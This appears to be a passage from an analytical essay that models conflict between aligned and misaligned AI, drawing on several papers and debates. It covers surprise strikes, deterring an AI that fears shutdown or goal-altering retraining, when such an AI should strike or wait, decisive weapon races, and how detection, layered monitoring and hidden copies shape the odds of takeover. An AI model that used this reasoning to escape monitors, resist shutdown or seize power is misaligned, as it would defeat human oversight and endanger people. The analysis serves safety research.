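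Doubling the capabilities of both sides makes this much worse. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Discovery is now too slow to keep up with that growth, so the average number of exploits has no upper limit. This happens because a few flaws go unnoticed for very long and draw very many attackers, not because attackers exploit every flaw endlessly.

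Under the same condition, if attackers in this example double their speed, defenders must multiply theirs by more than 2.2, and if attackers become ten times faster, defenders must become more than 15 times faster. The result depends on attackers recruiting others indefinitely. In Cosandal and colleagues' second model, interest in each flaw fades with time and the average stays finite.

Faster repair can also deter attackers who care about costs. In a game that Majumdar and Chavan analyse, an attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold proportional to how productive the attacker's searching is. If AI multiplies all three by ten, the threshold rises tenfold but the product of the defender's two rates rises a hundredfold, so deterrence becomes easier. If repair does not speed up, both rise tenfold and deterrence gets no easier.

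None of this helps defenders who don't invest. In the 100-flaw illustration, if defenders stay at one unit of effort while attackers grow from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the number of flaws that only attackers know rises from 3.5 to 23 and then to 37. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) similarly finds that successful exploits rise disproportionately when attackers use AI and defenders don't.

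*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* concerns organisations that lag behind in this way, and starts from the finding that there are more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. These organisations are on the part of the curve where attackers gain most from growth. Shared repairs, which *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* counts as an advantage for defenders, could help them catch up cheaply. But a hospital that never updates its old software benefits little, even if a large share of the world's AI is aligned.

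### Whether the balance has changed in the past

In all these models, the balance between attack and defence can move a long way. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that historically it rarely has. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths as a share of world population, which shows large swings but no long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. Similarly, computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. One possible explanation is that every attacker also has to defend itself. A state that invents a powerful weapon has to expect its rivals to copy it, so it has a strong reason to develop protection against it.

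*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in war do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how many wars there are and how long they last. Strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest a less stable balance. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1%.

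The deadliest wars have also become deadlier, according to the reply. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population first appear after 1600. A reader objected that this may only show that modern wars involve more countries at once, since the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people and barely affected the global figure. The objection is fair, and it also weakens Tabarrok's case, because a global average can stay level while individual societies are destroyed.

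History is also a poor test of the effect of growth. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that past technology rarely increased the number of soldiers as directly as software can increase the number of flaws a side finds, and armies have not grown a thousandfold in a few years, as the number of AI copies might.

Even if the balance returns to normal in the long run, a temporary advantage may be enough for a takeover. States have often conquered others permanently with an advantage that didn't last. An AI may also not need to protect itself from its own weapons. The reply gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed shelters, but the AI would hardly be affected, provided it no longer needed people to maintain its machines.

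## Surprise attacks and decisive breakthroughs

A temporary advantage is most dangerous when an attacker can use it before anyone has time to respond. The required ratios given so far are for conflicts that both sides enter with all their capacity and roughly the same technology. But a misaligned AI that strikes without warning could destroy much of the defence before it can fight back, and one that discovers a powerful enough weapon might win whatever the ratio.

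### How surprise raises the required ratio

Suppose a surprise strike destroys a fraction x of the aligned side's capacity, D. The aligned side then fights with (1 − x)D, so before the strike it needs a ratio of R/(1 − x), where R is the ratio it would need without surprise. The table uses an attack advantage (k) of 3 and a decisiveness (r) of 1, with the aligned share in brackets.

| Fraction destroyed (x) | Ratio for an even chance | Ratio to hold with 90% |
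|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (75%) | 27 (96.4%) |
| 0.5 | 6 (85.7%) | 54 (98.2%) |
| 0.9 | 30 (96.8%) | 270 (99.6%) |
| 0.99 | 300 (99.7%) | 2,700 (99.96%) |

Losing half of the defence only doubles the required ratio, R, but losing 99% multiplies it by 100. A defender can therefore gain a lot by protecting a small part of its capacity. If a tenth of the aligned systems are certain to survive, surprise can't multiply R by more than ten.

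Some strikes will fail to surprise the defender. A defender with 27 times the attacker's capacity holds 90% of the time without surprise, and 47% of the time when a surprise strike destroys nine tenths of its systems. If surprise works half the time, the defence holds about 69% of the time. To get back to 90%, it needs about 138 times the attacker's capacity.

The aligned side can also strike first. If it finds a misaligned AI and shuts down 80% of its copies before the others react, it needs only a fifth of the ratio it would otherwise need to deal with the rest. As in any counterattack, though, k would depend on the misaligned AI's own defences.

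Spreading aligned systems across more data centres reduces x. If they run in ten equal data centres and an attacker can disable five before the alarm goes off, x is 0.5. If they run in 100, x is 0.05. Spreading out the hardware need not weaken the defence of any one target, because a defender with computers in 100 places can still use all of them to defend one threatened network, as long as the connections survive.

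Dispersal protects much less against a flaw that every site shares. A reserve that runs different software, or stays disconnected from the internet, would be harder for an attacker to reach. But it can't do much useful work while it waits, and it helps only if it can reconnect safely before the attacker has won.

### Retaliation against an attacker with little to lose

A defender that cannot prevent a surprise attack may still be able to make it unattractive, as nuclear deterrence does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* points out that nuclear weapons would greatly favour the attacker if a quick strike could destroy all of the enemy's forces. If enough forces survive to hit back, even the winner suffers enormous losses. The paper defines a "Pyrrhic victory condition", under which war causes such heavy losses that peace is better than an attack that is certain to succeed.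 When this condition holds, neither state attacks, however much the balance favours offence.

AI might weaken this kind of deterrence between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that these fears alone could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

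Deterring a misaligned AI is a different problem, because the AI may expect to lose everything if it does nothing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI that receives one unit of reward in each period it keeps running and values the next period's reward at g times the present one. It compares two plans:

1. If the AI cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p in each period. Its expected reward is 1/(1 − g(1 − p)).
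2. If the AI confronts humans, it pays a cost C, receives nothing in the first period, and then collects its reward for ever. This is worth g/(1 − g) − C.

With g at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI and confronting humans is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore confronts humans if the cost of doing so, C, is less than about 49 units. The model represents an aligned AI as one for which C is so high that confrontation is never the better option.

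In the model, confrontation always succeeds. The last two columns of the table illustrate what happens if it can fail, assuming that failure leads to immediate shutdown, the attempt has no other cost, k is 3 and r is 1. "Ratio that deters" is the lowest ratio of aligned to misaligned capacity at which the AI would rather cooperate.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost the AI accepts if success is certain | Lowest chance of success it accepts | Ratio that deters |
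|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 92% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 49 | 51% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 90 | 9% | 29 |
| 50% | 97 | 2% | 147 |

An AI that expects to run for a long time will attack only if it is very likely to win, but one that expects humans to shut it down soon will attack even with little chance of winning, so the aligned side needs a far larger lead to deter it. The paper proves that its model has no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because rational humans will try to shut the AI down first. Knowing this gives the AI more reason to attack, which can create a vicious circle.

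Retaliation helps deter an attack by making success less valuable. If surviving defenders could destroy half of the AI's winnings, an AI with a 10% chance of shutdown per period would need an 18.5% chance of success to justify attacking, instead of 9%. The ratio needed to deter it would fall from 29 to about 13. But retaliation cannot do much to an AI that has already failed and expects to be deleted.

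It may also be hard to find something to retaliate against. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that limits on human wars depend on symmetry, because each side has cities and civilians that the other could harm. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be in human cities, where bombing them would kill the people the defence is supposed to protect. He suggests creating symmetry deliberately, for example by giving AI systems their own territory. They would then have something to lose, but a misaligned AI could also gain a secure base.

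### When a weaker side strikes and when it waits

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* concludes that an AI should confront humans immediately or never. It assumes that waiting doesn't make the AI stronger, so delay only gives humans more chances to shut it down. If the AI's power were growing, it would have a reason to wait.

Suppose aligned capacity is 27 times misaligned capacity, k is 3 and r is 1. An attack by the misaligned AI would have a 10% chance of success now, or 18% in a year if the AI doubles its capacity relative to the aligned side by then. Waiting is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 55% chance of surviving the year with its goals unchanged. If the AI already had an 80% chance of winning, the same doubling would raise that chance only to 89%, so waiting would be worthwhile only if its chance of surviving the year with its goals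 unchanged were above 90%.

Weak attackers have more to gain from waiting, as long as they are catching up. If the aligned side is pulling ahead, a weak attacker's chances get worse each year, so it should attack immediately or give up.

Individual AI systems may not have much time to act. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI that is still in training and wants something its developers didn't intend. Further training might replace its goal with another, which would be a catastrophe from the AI's point of view, even if humans didn't care which of the two strange goals it had. Its developers might also abandon it for a better model. Such an AI may try to seize power while it is still fairly weak, instead of waiting for a better chance that might go to a successor with different goals.

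Early attempts are easier to defeat, and they would warn people about later ones, but they are still dangerous if there are many. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

Whether an attack happens also depends on whether the two sides can reach an agreement. Goldstein applies a standard model from political science in which war is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). So both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40%. Such a division always exists if the sides agree about their chances and can trust each other to keep the bargain.

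Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would meet either condition. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and humans may be overconfident. Suppose humans think they have a 90% chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 40% chance. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, humans will insist on at least 72% of the original total and the AI on at least 32%. These add up to 104%, so no agreement can satisfy both.

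The problem of trust is worst when one side is growing quickly. Suppose humans and an AI divide the same amount of resources in each of two rounds, and the winner of a war keeps 80% of the resources in that round and any later one. Humans have an 80% chance of winning now, so war is worth 1.28 rounds of resources to them. By the second round, the AI would have a 95% chance of winning and would demand at least 76% of that round's resources. Even if it let humans have everything in the first round, they would get at most 1.24 rounds of resources in total. Humans do better to attack now, and the AI, foreseeing this, may attack first. If the AI's chance of winning in the second round were below 90%, both sides could prefer a deal.

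Goldstein concludes that limiting the growth of AI capabilities would make war less likely. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can continue through gradual shifts in power, which makes sudden jumps the more serious danger. His argument concerns AIs roughly as powerful as humans. A much stronger AI would lose little by fighting and have little reason to bargain.

Surprise can prevent a deal even if neither side is growing. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that a first-strike advantage leads directly to war only when it exceeds the costs of fighting, which it describes as rare. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of acceptable agreements. If the two sides are equal, k and r are both 1, and war destroys a fifth of the resources, a deal becomes impossible only when a strike would destroy more than 40% of the other side's capacity. An attack between states would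 have to be exceptional to do that much damage, but an attack between AI systems that share the same software flaws might not.

### Why an intermediate attack advantage can be worst

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states fare worst when the advantage of attack is intermediate, so cheaper attack does not always make things worse. The paper models two identical states whose chances of winning follow the contest formula with r = 1, and its measure of offensive advantage is the same as k.

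When k is very low, each state can deter the other with few arms. As k rises, deterrence takes more arms, which leaves both states poorer even if they never fight. Eventually no amount of arms they can afford is enough, and war becomes the only outcome.

Once attack is easier than defence, a further rise in k can reduce arms spending and shorten wars. Extra arms make the most difference when k is 1. An attacker that matches the defender's arms then wins half the time, and adding 10% to its arms raises this to 52.4%. When k is 9, the same addition raises its chance only from 90% to 90.8%, so states that expect a war with a high k spend less on arms. These wars are also shorter, because an attack is more likely to settle the outcome than to end in stalemate. When neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, peace requires heavy spending and wars are long and destructive.

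Part of this result applies to AI. At a moderate k, the aligned side might have to devote a huge share of its resources to defence and still face a long struggle. But the benefit of a very high k depends on counting both states' welfare equally. A quick war between similar states leaves one of them in charge and ends the need to prepare for the next war. A quick victory by a misaligned AI could leave no humans to benefit from the peace, so a higher k is worse for the aligned side.

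The paper recommends caution even for states, because leaders have often expected quick victories that never came. Its examples include Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. An AI could make the same mistake, and a failed takeover attempt might still kill a great many people.

### Winning every decisive race

Surprise attacks reduce the defence that a given ratio provides. A decisive breakthrough would make the ratio irrelevant, because whoever used it first would win outright. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses several possible "superweapons". A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would give its user great power but would not cancel enemies' nuclear deterrent. A missile defence that prevented any retaliation could bring what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", which comes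 much closer to a decisive breakthrough. The paper adds that there are probably some superweapons no one can yet foresee.

If each side's chance of making a discovery first is proportional to its research capacity, an aligned side with a share s of total capacity has probability s of making a given discovery first. Its chance of being first to all of m independent discoveries is then s^m.

| Decisive races | Chance that a 90% share wins them all | Share needed for a 95% chance | Matching ratio |
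|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 19 |
| 3 | 73% | 98.3% | 58 |
| 10 | 35% | 99.5% | 194 |
| 30 | 4% | 99.8% | 584 |

The required ratio grows almost in proportion to the number of races because the defence fails if it loses even one. The ratio grows with the number of targets for the same reason. An aligned side that outnumbers its opponent nine to one will probably lose at least one of ten races.

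No one knows how many such breakthroughs exist, and Fearon's confidence in countermeasures suggests there may be very few. The races may also not be independent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. If so, whoever develops it first may also win every later race. The first race would then decide all ten, and an aligned side with a 90% share would have a 90% chance of winning them all, compared with 35% if the races were independent.

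Luck may also matter less than the formula assumes. Suppose a weapon requires three successive discoveries, neither side can copy the other, and the aligned side has a 90% chance of making each new discovery. Its chance of completing all three first is 99.1%, because the opponent has to be lucky several times. With ten such weapons, its chance of winning every race is 92%. But if the opponent could steal the results of the first two stages, the race would again depend on a single discovery.

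### How long it takes to use a discovery

A discovery doesn't win a war until someone has built and used the weapon. If this takes long enough, the other side may make the same discovery and prepare a defence. Let T be the time that the aligned side has in which to catch up, and let μ be the average number of times a year that the two sides together would make a given discovery if each kept searching independently. The chance of losing follows in three steps:

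1. The misaligned side makes the discovery first with probability 1 − s.
2. The aligned side makes discoveries at a rate of sμ, so the chance that it fails to make this one within the next T years is e^(−sμT).
3. The chance that the misaligned side leads by more than T is therefore (1 − s)e^(−sμT).

The table sets μ at one discovery a year.

| Time to catch up (T) | Chance of losing one race with a 90% share | Chance of losing at least one of ten | Share needed for 95% safety over ten races |
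|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% (ratio 194) |
| 6 months | 6.4% | 48% | 99.2% (ratio 118) |
| 1 year | 4.1% | 34% | 98.6% (ratio 72) |
| 3 years | 0.7% | 6.5% | 91.9% (ratio 11) |

A delay of three years reduces the required ratio by a factor of 17. The size of the reduction depends on the product of μ and T. If AI makes research ten times faster while factories take just as long to build, the aligned side has far more chances to catch up. If construction speeds up as much as research does, the product stays the same and so does the reduction.

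T also depends on how long the defence takes to build. If a weapon takes two years to deploy and the countermeasure takes 18 months, the aligned side has only six months to catch up. Some countermeasures may take longer than the attack. A pathogen might need one laboratory, while protection against it could require new ventilation in millions of buildings. If the defence takes a year longer than the attack, the aligned side has to make the discovery at least a year before its opponent. With a 90% share and one discovery a year, it fails 19% of the time.

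Sabotage could make T longer. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disrupt rival projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. In the example with a 90% share, delaying the misaligned side by another year would reduce its chance of winning from 4.1% to 1.7%.

But the fear of a breakthrough can itself start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that expects to lose an AI race might consider doing the same to a rival's AI programme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of war before any state has developed superintelligence.

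### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

A 2025 debate about how AI might take over the world depended largely on T. That April, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario with two endings. In the worse one, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the economy. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

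Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). His main objection was that the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario also forecasts that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

Buterin thinks existing ideas could make the biological attack much harder. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of disease fourfold, immediate notification of infected people threefold, and modest improvements to immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A carrier who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, so an outbreak would shrink. Continuous screening for unknown viruses would make it harder to release one unnoticed.

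He also expects defence to win in cybersecurity eventually, once developers can use AI to find every serious flaw before they release a program. He wants people to have their own AI advisers to guard against persuasion, and these advisers can be slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate people.

These measures don't have to guarantee victory. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This is plausible for Consensus-1, which has a lot to lose and no urgent reason to attack, but much less plausible for an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month.

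Buterin names three conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need defences. The first two conditions keep x low. He concludes that spreading AI capabilities widely may be safer than helping one trusted developer get far ahead, because no one could resist that developer's AI if it got far ahead and turned out to be misaligned.

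### Is a six-month lag too long?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly superintelligence could defeat any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then. If the aligned AIs are six months behind, he fears they will lose, because the stronger AI could invent a strategy they haven't considered or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that.

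Tom Davidson, of the AI research organisation Forethought, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. If he is right, the world could be much safer even if only one developer solves alignment, and merging all developers into a single project would be a mistake.

In the model's terms, Kokotajlo thinks T is shorter than six months and Davidson thinks it is several years. But the lag may also reduce the aligned side's effective share of research. Suppose the two sides have equal computing power, the misaligned AI is six months ahead, and improvements in AI double research speed every two months. The misaligned side then does research eight times as fast, which leaves the aligned side with an effective share of 11%. The table gives the chance that the misaligned side wins a single decisive race under different assumptions,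 if the two sides together make one discovery a year.

| Time for research speed to double | Aligned share after a six-month lag | T = 3 months | T = 1 year | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never doubles | 50% | 44% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 year | 41% | 53% | 39% | 17% |
| 2 months | 11% | 86% | 80% | 64% |
| 1 month | 1.5% | 98% | 97% | 94% |

A three-year delay helps a great deal if research speeds up gradually, but very little if the leader's research becomes dozens of times faster. Davidson's position therefore depends both on construction being slow and on the follower making the relevant discoveries during the delay.

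It may well do so if discoveries come quickly. With an effective share of 11% and a T of three years, raising the rate from one discovery a year to ten cuts the aligned side's chance of losing from 64% to 3%. With a T of three months, the chance of losing at ten discoveries a year is still 67%. Davidson's argument is strongest if AI research is very fast and factories are slow. Kokotajlo expects the factories to be fast too, and describes an "industrial explosion" that gives the leading AI a huge army of robots and drones.

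The same defences can therefore succeed at one goal and fail at another. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total victory, and he thinks the real outcome would probably be messier than the one in "AI 2027". But if Consensus-1 commands the combined military production of the United States and China, secure computer networks won't protect France from an invasion.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also differ over whether defenders should make everyone harder to harm or go after the attackers. Buterin prefers protection, because a powerful AI could take over a system built for surveillance and attack. Kokotajlo also prefers protection where it works, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armour.

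### Whether anyone would build the defence

All these calculations assume that the aligned side uses whatever time it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI, questioned this in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He asked why no one had built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by AI before such delusions became a problem. Covid-19 also didn't lead governments to stop risky experiments on viruses, let alone invest massively in defence. If people start building a countermeasure only after a disaster, a long T gives them little protection, and the aligned side could lose even with 99% of the world's AI.

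Yudkowsky's examples show that defences often come late, but they involve dangers that most people didn't regard as threats to civilisation. Governments might react faster to an obvious takeover attempt, although an attacker would try not to make its attempt obvious.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski made two further objections. First, a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that humans can describe, so showing that bioweapons might fail doesn't show that humans would survive. This is a fair criticism of any estimate based on known weapons, including the values of k and T used here. But a reserve that survives many kinds of attack can still protect against some that nobody has foreseen.

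Demski's second objection is that the best AIs would have to design the defences. If these AIs were misaligned and working together, they could fail to produce anything that would stop them. Thousands of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. The share s could then be close to zero even with many separate developers.

Davidson thought that humans might catch such sabotage. They could ask both an AI and independent human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good idea. He admitted that a company might not do this. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders already disagree about which safety measures AI companies should take, so neglecting important ones doesn't prove that a company is malicious. An AI could similarly hide its intentions behind choices that look reasonable.

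Misaligned AIs may also fail to cooperate with each other. Davidson suggested that one of them could betray the others in return for a reward from humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, supported trying such deals but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would offer enough, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. Each AI that accepted an offer would reduce A and might increase D, so even a few deals could change the ratio substantially.

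### Attacks by AI that obeys its owner

A large share of well-behaved AI might not be enough for defence even if every AI obeyed its owner. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first general AIs to follow the orders of the people who control them. As more people acquire AIs that can improve themselves, someone may tell one to hide, build factories underground or in space, and develop weapons until it can take over. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins, so each owner has a reason to act before the others.

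The danger then depends on the number of owners. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of ordering an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 2.5% with five owners and 39% with 100. If a single attack is enough to win, the resources of the other 99 don't help. Herd thinks a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments might coexist for some time, as nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely.

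One commenter objected that if the first attack wins so easily, the first responsible owner could use the same advantage to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. If that is too difficult for the responsible owner, the commenter argued, an aggressor should have trouble as well. Herd answered that stopping everyone else might be possible but so bloody that decent people would put it off, leaving the opportunity to someone worse.

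Another commenter doubted that attack has such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third expected superhuman advisers to warn their owners that a race to strike first would end in disaster. Such warnings could restrain owners who want to avoid disaster, but the calculation above requires only one owner who doesn't. Herd hopes that the first governments with superhuman AI will recognise the danger, agree to stop the technology from spreading, and share its benefits widely enough for other countries to accept this.

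## Detecting misaligned action in time

A misaligned AI preparing an attack has good reason to hide it, and so does an owner who has ordered one. If their capacity grows in the meantime, the aligned side's lead shrinks before anyone knows there is a conflict. The success of the defence therefore depends on how much of that lead remains when it responds.

### How much margin a delay uses up

Suppose misaligned systems secretly hold 1% of all AI capacity, and their capacity doubles relative to aligned capacity every two months, perhaps because they steal computing power or earn money under false names. If the defence needs nine times the attacker's capacity, it remains sufficient until the ratio of aligned to misaligned capacity falls from 99 to 9, a factor of 11. That takes about three and a half doublings, so the aligned side has about seven months to notice and respond.

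Either starting with a tenth as much misaligned capacity or halving the speed of growth would extend this to about 14 months. The table shows the starting ratio the aligned side needs to have a nine-to-one advantage after each delay, with the aligned share in brackets.

| Delay before the defence responds | Doubling every two months | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
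| 1 month | 12.7 (92.7%) | 10.1 (91%) |
| 3 months | 25 (96.2%) | 12.7 (92.7%) |
| 12 months | 576 (99.8%) | 36 (97.3%) |
| 24 months | 36,864 (99.997%) | 144 (99.3%) |

The delay includes the time it takes to respond. Suppose the chance of discovering the misaligned systems is about 10% a month. They then have a 50% chance of staying hidden until the ratio falls to nine. If the chance of discovery rises in proportion to their capacity, because larger operations leave more traces, their chance of staying hidden that long is only 6%. But most of those discoveries come late in that period. If the aligned side needs two months to respond, it has to discover them within the first five, and it has a 27% chance of failing to do so.

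Companies have become much faster at noticing human intruders. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, cites figures showing that the detection lag fell from about 205 days to about 11, while the share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves stayed near 43% for a decade. In the illustration with two-month doublings, a 205-day delay raises the required starting ratio from 9 to 93, while an 11-day delay raises it only to about 10. But the figures can't include intrusions that nobody ever discovered, which matter most for hidden growth.

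### Layers that slow an intruder down

In the blockade model described earlier, at least one layer of defence has to stop the attacker. Lohn also models a "delay" strategy, in which every layer eventually gives way but getting through takes time, and the defenders use that time to find the intruder. The chance that an attacker gets through unseen follows in three steps:

1. The attacker needs a time τ to get past each of n layers.
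2. Defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ, so the attacker has a chance of e^(−λτ) of getting past one layer unseen.
3. Its chance of getting past all of them unseen is e^(−λτn).

If each layer takes a day and defenders make an average of one discovery per day of intrusion, λτ is 1. An attacker then has a 37% chance of getting past one layer unseen, but only about one chance in 22,000 of getting past ten. The table gives the number of layers that keep the chance of any breach at about 0.001.

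| Independent attempts | Layers if λτ = 1 | Layers if λτ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 million | 21 | 42 |
| 1 trillion | 35 | 70 |

As in the blockade model, a few more layers make up for a huge increase in the number of attempts. But the defence cannot easily tolerate attackers speeding up while its own monitoring doesn't. If attackers become twice as fast, λτ halves and the defence needs twice as many layers. If it keeps 21 layers and faces a million attempts, its chance of a breach rises from less than 0.1% to near certainty.

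If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same and a single attempt is no more likely to succeed. Faster attackers can make more attempts in the same period, but when λτ is 1, even a millionfold speedup on both sides requires only about 14 extra layers.

Lohn is unsure whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Many steps in an attack are already automatic or depend on something AI can't hurry, such as a person opening a fraudulent email or a network copying files. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly because fast activity sets off alerts. In this model, moving at half speed helps an attacker only if it cuts the rate of detection by more than half.

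The formula assumes that someone is watching every layer and that discovery ends the attack. If a misaligned AI can work on computers that no one monitors, λ is zero there and extra time doesn't help the defence.

### Attackers that learn from failure

An intelligent attacker may learn from each failed attempt. In the worst case that Lohn considers, each layer stops the first attempt and the attacker then knows exactly how to defeat it, so n layers fall after 2n attempts. His more general model works as follows:

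1. Each attempt has a probability p of breaking the layer it faces, and once a layer is broken, it stays broken for that attacker.
2. Getting through all n layers therefore takes about n(1 − p)/p failed attempts on average.
3. Each failed attempt has a probability d of revealing the attacker. Its chance of finishing undetected is (1 − d) raised to the number of failed attempts.

When p and d are small, the defence is viable if

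nd/p − ln(number of attackers) > 1

The left side should be a few units above 1 for the risk to be acceptable. The first term, nd/p, is roughly the number of times the defenders would expect to detect an attacker if it carried on to the end. The second term grows very slowly with the number of attackers, so even a large number adds little to what the defence needs.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the detection rate is 5% per attempt. The first term is 15 and the second is 11.5, which leaves 3.5. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5%. The table shows how this chance changes when only one number changes.

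| Change | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Twice as many attackers | 8.6% |
| 30 layers instead of 15 | 0.000002% |
| 40 attempts per layer instead of 20 | 0.000001% |
| 10% detection instead of 5% | 0.000001% |
| 4.1% detection | 50% |
| 2.5% detection | Almost 100% |

Doubling any one of the defensive factors reduces the risk to about 10^(−8). The last two rows are less reassuring, because a fall in the detection rate from 5% to 4.1% would make a breach as likely as not. Few defenders could measure their detection rate accurately enough to notice the difference. A defence that seems adequate by calculation therefore needs a large margin for error, which defenders can easily provide if layers are easy to add.

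Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening, and that defenders repair every broken layer whenever they catch someone. But copies of one AI might share everything. If they did, and the defenders removed each copy they caught without repairing anything, the copies would fail only about 285 times in total before succeeding, and would lose about 14 copies. Prompt repairs remove most of this advantage, because what the copies have learned stops being true. Quick repairs work for passwords and software, but less well for a weakness in the defenders' own AI model, which may take months to retrain.

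The model is too pessimistic in one respect because it leaves out repairs that, made after catching one attacker, can also shut out others. It is too optimistic if all the monitors miss the same kinds of attack.

### When the risk of being caught deters

Detection can also protect a target by discouraging attacks. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, studies this for people who compute something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants follow the rules and merely try to learn what they can, or that they will break any rule. Aumann and Lindell's "covert adversary" lies in between: it is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest participants catch a cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

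Whether a given ε is high enough depends on the stakes. An adversary that weighs gains against losses will cheat if

(1 − ε) × gain from success > ε × loss if caught

Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once ε reaches gain/(gain + loss). If the adversary would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 10% chance of detection is enough. If it would lose only a tenth of what it would gain, the chance has to be at least 91%.

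An attacker needs to stay unnoticed throughout an attack, which the security researcher David Bianco calls the "attacker's dilemma". Staying unnoticed is harder for a conspiracy, because any member might inform on the rest. If each of 100 members has an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But if the members are copies of one AI, their decisions are not independent, and perhaps none would inform.

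An AI that expects to be shut down soon is much harder to deter. In the earlier model of confrontation, the AI that faces a 10% chance of shutdown in each period will hold back only if its chance of being caught is above 91%, assuming that only detection can stop its attack.

For a takeover attempt, ε should count only detection that comes early enough to stop it. The prospect of being caught the next day may still deter a thief, but it won't deter an AI that expects to control the police by then. Punishment is also harder if the AI has hidden copies elsewhere, since it may lose very little when the defenders catch one copy.

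To be deterred, the attacker must also know that it is likely to be caught. Defenders benefit from keeping the details of their monitoring secret, because an attacker can't plan around a monitor it doesn't know about. But they have to reveal enough to make detection seem likely. An AI that never considers the risk won't be deterred, however good the monitoring is.

### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

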